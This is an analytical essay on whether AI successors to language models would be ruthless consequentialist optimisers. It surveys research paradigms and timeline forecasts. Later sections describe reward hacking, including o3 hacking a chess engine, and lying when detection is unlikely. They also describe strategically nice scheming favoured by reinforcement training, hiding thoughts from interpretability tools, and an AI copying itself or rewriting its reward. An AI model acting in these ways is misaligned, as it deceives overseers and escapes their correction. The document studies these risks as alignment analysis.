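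Such a system would belong to the modified-LLM branch, so the objection mainly counts against Byrnes's forecast of a new paradigm. If the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, much of the work is already done, and the rest may be easier than inventing a new paradigm.

### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI can't progress much further in fields such as mathematics and science by learning from human data. They proposed that an agent instead learn from one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, in which it acts and observes the results.

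The agent's rewards would come from measurements. If a user wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. For someone learning Spanish, it might depend on exam results. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and user feedback would correct the network when it rewarded the wrong things. The agent would also learn a world model and use it to plan.

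This is pure consequentialist optimisation. If developers rewarded a fitness agent when its user slept less, it would learn to keep the user awake, even if the human examples it had seen stayed the same.

Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which explains why Sequoia Capital invested, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic movements to major intellectual advances "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitation.

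Ineffable's founders have shown that reinforcement learning works extremely well in games, but AlphaStar, one of their best-known successes, also shows how useful imitation is. AlphaStar was a 2019 program that could beat top players of the strategy game StarCraft II. According to Kahn, three of the people who joined Silver in 2026 had worked on it with him. It began by imitating nearly a million human games, and its reinforcement learning penalised it for moving too far from human play. Without this help, a program that starts by acting at random in such a complicated game rarely gets far enough to learn what wins. Ineffable wants to do without human examples in a much wider world than StarCraft's.

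David Silver's choice of hardware suggests that he doesn't share Byrnes's view that superintelligence needs little computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Silver's project will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are made for large data centres.

Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. If they are right, Ineffable's superlearner will eventually learn all it can from its artificial world, or learn things that are true only there.

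Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His confidence comes partly from research on a related problem. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary networks on thousands of image tasks in sequence and found that the networks gradually lost their ability to learn new ones. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values, so the network always has some fresh capacity. It works, but telling kinds of pictures apart is much easier than developing a science. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

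### LeCun: planning to reduce a cost

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that an AI can learn mainly from text how the physical world works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a machine that learns first by watching. It sees part of a scene and predicts an abstract summary of the rest instead of every pixel. For example, if a car is approaching a tree-lined junction, the machine should predict where the car will go and ignore the movement of each leaf.

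To act, the machine imagines several sequences of actions, predicts their results and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Designers fix part of this cost in advance, much as evolution built in pain and hunger. The machine learns the other part, a critic that forecasts future costs:

total cost of a plan = built-in cost along the way + critic's forecast of later cost

Suppose a robot can reach a cup by a direct route at a cost of 1 or by a longer route at a cost of 3. The critic predicts an additional cost of 10 for the direct route, because the arm will probably break a glass, and none for the longer one. The totals are 11 and 3, so the robot takes the longer route. If its designers stopped counting broken glasses as a cost, the robot would take the direct route, even with the same training videos.

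Meta tested the idea on real robots in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a system that learned first from more than a million hours of video, without any rewards, and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To have a robot move an object, researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result. It searched for actions whose predicted outcome resembled that picture, carried out the first action, looked again and made a new plan. It succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models further.

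V-JEPA 2 chooses its actions by consequentialist optimisation. But this optimisation would be useless without an accurate world model, which the system learned almost entirely by prediction. It doesn't copy the people in its videos, since videos contain no motor commands. Byrnes's two sources explain how the robot picks an action, but not what it learned from a million hours of video.

### Chollet: searching for programs

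François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, with as little prior knowledge and practice as possible. In 2019 he designed a test of it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom and turns blue.

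Chollet wants AI to solve such problems by writing a short program that fits the examples. The difficulty is the number of possible programs, since 50 basic operations can form about 39 trillion programs of eight steps. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only about 390,000 remain. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop this combination of search and neural networks.

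In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far the search could get with no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for explanations that compress the data. Each explanation is a program plus a list of corrections for whatever the program gets wrong, and the best is roughly the one with the shortest total length. For example, a 200-bit program that reproduces a set of grids exactly beats a 50-bit program that needs 300 bits of corrections.

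AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original ARC-AGI, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Language models have scored much higher with far more computing power. A second version of AlexNot rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data.

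A program that finds a physical law without copying people or acting on the world does not fit easily into Byrnes's argument. He could reply that AlexNot searches for high scores by an evolutionary method, which he groups with reinforcement learning. That is true of its mechanism, but the score measures how well a program explains existing data. AlexNot never compares possible futures or tries to bring one about. To run a company, it would need a goal and a way of acting, and finding good explanations provides neither.

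### Sutskever: learning more from less

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to work on superintelligence without selling products along the way. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling. He thought the biggest problem was that models generalise much worse than people.

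Sutskever compared a language model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well and goes on to have the better career. Developers train models like the first student, on huge numbers of similar problems, and the models then make elementary mistakes at work.

He suggested that people learn faster partly because of a value function, which does the same job as MuZero's critic. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. People may use emotions to judge how well things are going long before they see the final result.

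Sutskever's idea of superintelligence is close to Byrnes's. He imagined an eager and extremely able 15-year-old who knows no profession but can learn all of them on the job. He declined to explain how his company would build such a learner, and it had released no model by then. His interest in value functions suggests reinforcement learning, but better generalisation could equally come from a new way of learning by prediction. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company's approach supports Byrnes's claim.

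### Bengio: a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the best counterexample to Byrnes's claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to account for data, and another uses them to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is.

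Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the design's central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A language model estimates which words will come next, so if many people mistake Sydney for Australia's capital, it may give that mistake a fairly high probability. The Predictor should give a high probability to the statement that many people make this mistake, but a low probability to the statement that Sydney is the capital.

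Developers prepare the training data so that the Predictor can make this distinction. They record measurements, the results of computer programs and proved theorems as facts. They record everything else as statements, noting who made each one, where and when. If a blogger claims that a herb cures cancer, the data record only that the blogger wrote this, and the Predictor has to judge from other evidence whether the claim is true. This way, it learns about human goals and lies without learning to produce them.

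A predictor might still try to make its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. To prevent this, LawZero bases the training score only on how well the Predictor's probabilities fit a fixed set of data, never on what happens after it gives an answer. The Predictor can forecast the consequences of an answer if someone asks, but training never rewards it for preferring some consequences to others.

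The Predictor therefore has neither of Byrnes's two sources. It doesn't do what a person would do, and it doesn't choose outputs for their effects. LawZero thinks an AI can have arbitrarily deep understanding without having any preference about how the world turns out.

Bengio and colleagues say that such an AI could also design experiments without a reinforcement learning agent. One standard way is to calculate how much each experiment would reduce uncertainty. Suppose two theories are equally likely, so that the uncertainty is one bit. A laboratory could run either of two experiments:

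| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if theory 1 is true | Chance if theory 2 is true | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |

Experiment A is clearly better, and the Predictor could supply all the probabilities. But something still has to compare the experiments and choose the one with the highest score, which is small-scale consequentialist optimisation. LawZero accepts this, but wants any such goal-seeking to happen in a separate program that people can read and check. The Predictor would also estimate whether each answer might cause harm.

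Byrnes has a stronger objection. There are unlimited possible theories, and he thinks people become good at science by learning which thoughts are worth pursuing, which he counts as reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a neural network to estimate the probabilities directly, without going through every theory. That works if the network has learned what kinds of explanations tend to be good. It is an open question whether it would still work in a completely new field, where the right theory looks like nothing in its training data.

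The public case for the design is still mainly theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, given certain assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. LawZero says those assumptions need testing. Even if they hold, the argument covers only safety, so a harmless Predictor could still be a mediocre scientist. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that critics doubt the design would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

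### Whether a successor has to be consequentialist

The proposals support Byrnes's view that an AI would choose actions by their expected results. Brain-like AI, Silver and Sutton's agents and LeCun's robots all do this, while Chollet's and Bengio's designs don't choose actions until someone adds a goal. None of these researchers has found another way for an AI to act competently when it has no people to imitate.

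Agreement among so few designs isn't proof, however. Silver and Sutton have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, so their proposal was likely to use it. Byrnes and LeCun both took animals as a model, and animals have to act to survive. As one commenter told Byrnes, brain-like AI is only one of many possible successors to language models.

The proposals give less support to Byrnes's claim that a successor's power would come from consequentialist optimisation. LeCun's machine learns most of what it knows by prediction, and the brain largely does too in Byrnes's own account. Only Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn nearly everything from its own actions and rewards, and even their agents would learn to predict the world before planning in it.

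How much the Predictor counts against Byrnes's claim depends on the definition of superintelligence. If the Predictor could answer scientific and practical questions better than large groups of experts, it could arguably meet Genewein and colleagues' standard without choosing any actions. But it couldn't found a company, and it would do nothing if left alone in the sealed box. Byrnes's claim is therefore well supported for AIs that work without people, but not for every AI that could outthink people.

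That exception may be short-lived, because companies want AI that acts. According to Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that it didn't act. Bengio has since told 80,000 Hours that the same predictor can be the basis for an agent with similar guarantees of honesty. Such an agent would use consequentialist optimisation, as Byrnes expects, but most of its ability could still come from a predictor that has no goals.

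## When a new paradigm might arrive, and who might invent it

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that superintelligence need not be decades away even if it requires a successor to language models. People who think it does require one often conclude otherwise. Alexander sees a fair chance that the next paradigm will arrive by the early 2030s, because today's is only about nine years old.

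### Guessing from a paradigm's age

Alexander uses Lindy's law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a rule of thumb for guessing how much longer something will last when you know only its age. He gives the example of a geyser. It will probably erupt in the next hour if it last erupted ten minutes ago, but almost certainly won't if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous wait.

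The law assumes that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. The transformer dates from 2017. A successor will arrive within three years only if the transformer's whole life is shorter than 12 years, which would mean that at least three-quarters of it is already over. The chance that a random moment falls in the last quarter is 25%. The same reasoning gives a general formula:

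chance of a successor within t years = t ÷ (t + age)

The chance reaches 50% after nine years but doesn't reach 90% until after 81 years. Alexander gives figures for transformers and for deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The table also shows the formula's results for other landmarks on his list.

| What the successor would replace | Year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
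|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human preferences | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformers | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer neural networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

When a new paradigm might arrive depends heavily on how radical the change has to be, and also on a choice of dates that is partly a matter of taste. Dating today's paradigm from ChatGPT instead of the transformer would alone raise the chance of a new one within five years from 36% to 56%.

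Estimating the chance of a new paradigm from the rate of past landmarks still depends on which landmarks count. Three landmarks have followed deep learning in 16 years, or one every 5.3 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within five years is 1 − e^(−5/5.3), or 61%. If only deep learning and the transformer count as new paradigms since 1967, the rate is one every 29.5 years and the five-year chance is 16%. People also remember small recent advances better than small old ones, which makes progress seem to speed up.

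A bigger weakness is that a successor as important as the transformer might still not lead to superintelligence. If only one in three such successors would, a 25% chance that the next one arrives within three years means only about an 8% chance that it arrives by then and leads to superintelligence.

Alexander answers the objection that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones by saying that growing fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He also doesn't expect a long delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

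A new paradigm may need more than computers, though. The text used to train transformers was already on the internet, but building a good enough environment for Silver and Sutton's agents to practise in could take years.

### The price of a human lifetime

One commenter who debated Byrnes argued that we should expect a new paradigm fairly soon even if language models had never existed. Running as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can already afford many experiments on this scale, which may be enough to make human-level AI possible.

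Another commenter was unconvinced because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. If language models turned out to be a dead end, this commenter would be relieved and would see no reason to expect something much better within five or ten years.

The history of computing costs weakens that objection. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a lifetime's computation would have cost nearly $90 million in 2010 and $38 billion in 1995. A neuroscientist who had guessed the right algorithm in 1995 could not have run it long enough to learn that it was right.

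However, $200,000 would pay for only one attempt with a design that already works. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design, and researchers would also have to pay for their failed attempts. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress usually comes from better ways of narrowing the search. The commenter who made the argument didn't think cheap computing alone justified more than about a 25% chance within ten years.

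Byrnes expects progress towards brain-like AI to depend on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. At these prices, a small group could afford to try many ideas. He accepts that people rarely overlook a very profitable technology for years after it becomes possible, but he cites wheeled suitcases as an exception. That example doesn't help his case much, since far fewer people were looking for a better suitcase than are now looking for better AI. His reply to the point about neuroscience is stronger. He expects that once someone understands in outline how the brain works things out, their colleagues will quickly fill in the details from the 100,000 or so existing neuroscience papers.

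### DeepMind's four routes

When Alexander wrote, many people who thought language models would be enough expected AGI in three to five years, so he could argue that needing a new paradigm made little difference. Some forecasters have since moved their AGI estimates to 2027 or 2028. His formula gives only a 10% chance of a successor to the transformer within a year, so needing one would now mean a real delay, unless AI speeds up the search.

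Of DeepMind's four routes from AGI to superintelligence, only scaling has a record that forecasters can extrapolate. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by three. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. The other routes are a new paradigm, groups of human-level AIs that become superintelligent by dividing up work, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then makes further improvements faster.

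These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can help another. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, but are most likely to come after attempts to improve the current paradigm stop working.

They also take seriously Byrnes's worry that an AI trained on human concepts can't form its own. They call this limit the abstraction barrier and think that removing it may require a paradigm shift towards learning by interaction.

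Recursive self-improvement matters most for timing, because it could shorten the other three routes. AI can improve its successors by inventing better designs, producing better training data or organising teams of specialists. Only better designs could amount to a new paradigm. If the first doubling of research speed took 12 months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 24 months. In practice, the time needed to run large experiments and make chips would limit research speed, though nobody knows at what level.

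### Language models as inventors

Suppose Claude works out a brain-like learning algorithm in 2028. Superintelligence might then come from a new paradigm, as Byrnes expects, but its timing would have depended on language models. Anyone who had dismissed near-term superintelligence because language models can't reach it would have been wrong in practice.

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the assessment's method and main figures.

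METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier pace.

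METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that information to judge whether AI is finding new methods or refining existing ones.

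Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than twice the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
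2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute), so making it 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the increase in labour to perhaps 10 times.

Genewein and colleagues' growth rates lead to a similar result for the first step. In a normal year, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 and compute grows by a factor of 3.75, so effective compute grows by a factor of 11.25. Making two years of progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 11.25², or about 127. Compute would still grow only by a factor of 3.75, so algorithms would have to improve by a factor of about 34, which takes about 3.2 years at the old pace.

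Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's staff said on average in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, an even higher figure than Cotra's. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Under Cotra's formula, even 100 times the labour would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

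All these figures describe the improvement of language models, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Nobody has measured whether AI speeds up the search for a different paradigm. If it doubled the pace of that search, three years would count as six in Alexander's formula, and the chance of a successor to the transformer would rise from 25% to 40%. If it raised the pace by a factor of 1.4, the chance would be 32%.

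One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This should help anyone who already has a promising alternative to language models, but it helps less if the hard part of finding a new paradigm is recognising that a strange idea deserves months of work.

Research on AI safety shows a similar contrast. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But developers could measure all ten failures, so the agents could find out what helped.

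Models have been much worse at judging untested ideas. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

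METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. That may change soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

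For now, the most likely inventor of a new paradigm is a person who chooses the ideas and has AI agents test them. That favours large companies, which have stronger unreleased models and can run many more copies of them, over the small groups Byrnes has in mind. But these companies also have the most reason to use those copies to improve the language models they already sell.

### What forecasters were asked

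Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters answered different questions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Two weeks later, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported a forecast by Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can.

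The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about scaling for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
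|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The update's authors, November 2026 | When will AI be able to replace the best human AI researchers? | Probably in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | The same authors | Will AI beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028? | 35–65% |
| Shane Legg | One person, November 2026 | Will minimal AGI arrive before 2028? | Provisionally 65% |
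| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts and superforecasters, April and May 2026 | If it happens this century, when will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| AAAI | 475 people, mostly academics, before March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |

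Different questions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project gives AI a substantial chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, even though that is at least as hard as beating very good professionals in every office job. The institute's panel answered before METR's assessment and the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, so it might give earlier dates now. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so its forecast shares many of the uncertainties in METR's figures.

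Neither group was asked what kind of AI would reach these milestones. Someone who answered 2050 might have expected a long search for a new paradigm, or thought that some occupations would be very hard to master. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that language models can at least take over AI research, but those automated researchers could then build a different kind of AI.

Legg and his co-authors, including Genewein, think AGI will need some "evolutions" of today's methods, such as continual learning. Given his forecast, Legg presumably expects those to come soon. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis's prediction in May that AGI could arrive within four years reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical approach.

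AAAI's survey is the only one in the table that includes a question about the current approach, and it is now mainly useful as a record of opinion in early 2025. Developers have since changed their methods as well as scaling them up, so the strength of models in late 2026 doesn't show that the doubters were wrong about scaling alone. The survey also didn't cover how large an advance respondents thought was missing or how long it would take to find. A researcher who answered "very unlikely" could have expected a completely new kind of AI in 2050, or a better way to train language models within a year.

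## Whether consequentialist optimisation makes an AI ruthless

Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents a technique to prevent it. By "ruthless" he means that the AI would lie, cheat or steal whenever this served its aims, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died. He expects this whether superintelligence comes from a new paradigm or from modified language models, because both would get their power from consequentialist optimisation.

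In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that, without new techniques, every superintelligence would be ruthless. He is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, and he accepts that an AI with some concern for others could still treat people cruelly, as many humans have.

### From "don't lie" to "don't get caught"

An optimiser searches for the actions that score best, including ones its designers never considered. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when an AI gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

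In a well-known case that *Foom & Doom 2* mentions, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, but none for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

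Language models do this too. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against the program Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs. The test was extreme, because the models had no hope of beating Stockfish legitimately.

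Byrnes thinks that optimisation would distort a rule against lying in a similar way, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". A training program can penalise only the lies that it or a human overseer detects, so the AI's expected gain from a lie is:

expected gain = benefit of the lie − chance of detection × penalty

If a lie brings a benefit of 2 and the penalty for being caught is 10, an AI gains on average by lying whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 2%, but it also gives the AI more reason to learn how to hide its lies. A fully honest AI and one that lies only when nobody will notice both receive no penalties.

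Byrnes calls reward functions "behaviourist" if they depend only on what an AI visibly does. He thinks the human brain also rewards or punishes some of a person's thoughts, and that this is how people come to care about each other. He is trying to work out how to write a similar reward function for an AI.

Even a perfect reward function might not be enough. An AI that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward, and the estimate may be wrong for a plan unlike any the AI has tried. Usually the real reward corrects the mistake afterwards. But if the plan is to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

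### What each stage of training favours

Today's language models seem mostly nice, and Byrnes doesn't think this niceness hides a plot. *Foom & Doom 2* explains the niceness with a deliberately simplified picture of training, which divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: sincerely nice behaviour, strategically nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal given a good opportunity, and behaviour that is grumpy, incoherent or otherwise unhelpful.

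Models learn far more sincere than strategic niceness from pretraining, because people who write kindly on the internet are seldom plotting something. Preference training then removes most of the unhelpful behaviour, but it doesn't change the ratio of sincere to strategic niceness, because the two look identical to the people or models doing the rating. RLVR rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to favour strategic behaviour.

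He gives no numbers, but a made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose strategic behaviour succeeds 10% more often than sincere behaviour because it includes cheating, and each round of RLVR makes behaviours more common in proportion to how often they succeed.

| Behaviour | After pretraining | After preference training | After 31 rounds of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely nice | 60% | 95% | 51% |
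| Strategically nice | 3% | 5% | 49% |
| Unhelpful | 37% | 0% | 0% |

A small advantage is enough to turn a 20 to 1 ratio into nearly equal shares. Byrnes based this part of his view on theory and on users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He describes an "exchange rate" at which developers give up sincerity to gain competence. They can improve the rate by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can avoid losing any sincerity at all.

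A commenter thought good enough oversight could reverse the advantage. An AI that kept looking for chances to cheat might do worse than one that just followed the rules, if those chances were rare and the punishment was severe. The commenter also argued that pretending to care about friends takes a lot of mental effort and usually fails, because people are good at reading each other.

Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, as when people discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks most people find lying emotionally exhausting because they aren't sociopaths. A capable scheming AI could also copy an honest AI's behaviour whenever honesty worked better, so training would at best favour neither. This argument is strong for a superintelligence but weaker for today's models, which often misjudge what they can get away with.

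Tools that read an AI's internal workings could help overseers catch a schemer. Byrnes assumes they would find one, but argues that repeating the same training would produce another schemer, and that training the AI until the tool stopped detecting scheming would teach it to hide its thoughts.

He expects the problem to be worse if superintelligence comes from a new paradigm. A brain-like AI wouldn't learn its behaviour by imitating human text, so it wouldn't be sincerely nice to begin with.

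### The case that pure imitation is safe

Byrnes considers imitation fairly safe because most of the people a model imitates aren't ruthless. Cohen and Hutter make a more detailed case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would allow everyone to die if they had such control. An AI that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator away from such mistakes.

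Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would cause human extinction. One, from Yudkowsky, is that predicting well requires choosing what to think about. A goal-directed part might develop inside the model to make those choices, then try to seize the world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices would only have affected the calculation of a prediction. The simplest account of its situation would include nothing beyond that calculation, so it would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world.

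Another argument is that a model might start treating its own output as a story about a superintelligence and continue it to the usual ending, in which the AI takes over the world. But human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so accurately imitating one wouldn't produce a plan that worked.

They also consider a hidden schemer that imitates people during training and waits for a chance to act. Some other part of the network would have to do the imitating, and the schemer would only approve the result, which they dismiss with "A rock could do that". Training would therefore tend to replace the schemer with something simpler or put its part of the network to better use, although they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

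Their case is convincing for an AI that only imitates individual people. Its implications for a million fast copies working together are less clear, since no group of people has ever been in that position. It also doesn't cover the leading language models of 2026, because developers train all of them with rewards. Like Byrnes, Cohen and Hutter say that reinforcement learners choose actions to maximise reward, even if they understand that people wanted something else.

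### Why most people aren't ruthless

The most obvious objection to Byrnes's argument is that people also plan and learn from rewards, yet most of them aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution gave people social instincts, which make kindness and fitting in rewarding for their own sake. He imagines a retired nurse snowed in with her dying daughter, and predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort their daughter even if nobody would ever know what they did.

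Byrnes guesses that these instincts amount to dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward function. Nobody knows what those lines would be. He thinks the human example makes a solution for AI likely but not certain, because kindness might also depend on growing up at human speed, in a human body and among other people.

One commenter doubted that the exact mechanism mattered, arguing that evolution produced sincere care by favouring people who seemed to be good allies, and that similar pressure on AIs might do the same. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped the human reward function over many generations, whereas programmers normally write an AI's reward function. Training then changes the AI's behaviour to suit that function and doesn't search for a better one.

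The commenter's point is still a problem for his argument, because evolution also selected people only by results. By his own reasoning, someone who single-mindedly plotted to have as many grandchildren as possible should have had more of them than someone who fell in love and made friends. He offers two reasons why people didn't evolve that way. Evolution couldn't build such an abstract goal into the brain, and people aren't good enough at long-term planning for such plotting to have worked. We couldn't rely on either limitation to protect us from a superintelligence, but the second suggests that AIs that plan about as well as people do could remain sincerely kind.

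### Character training and dilution

Developers already try to give language models a good character. In one common method, they write a description of how the model should behave, have the model produce answers that follow it, and train the model on those answers. A commenter suggested continuing this training while an AI learned new things, and thought it more than 50% likely that this would keep AIs nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

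Byrnes found the idea interesting but argued that it relies on human text. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had immediately lied, a model pretrained on that text would learn to lie from a description telling it to be honest. As continual learning moves a model's weights further from their pretrained state, developers have less reason to expect a written description to still have the effect they want.

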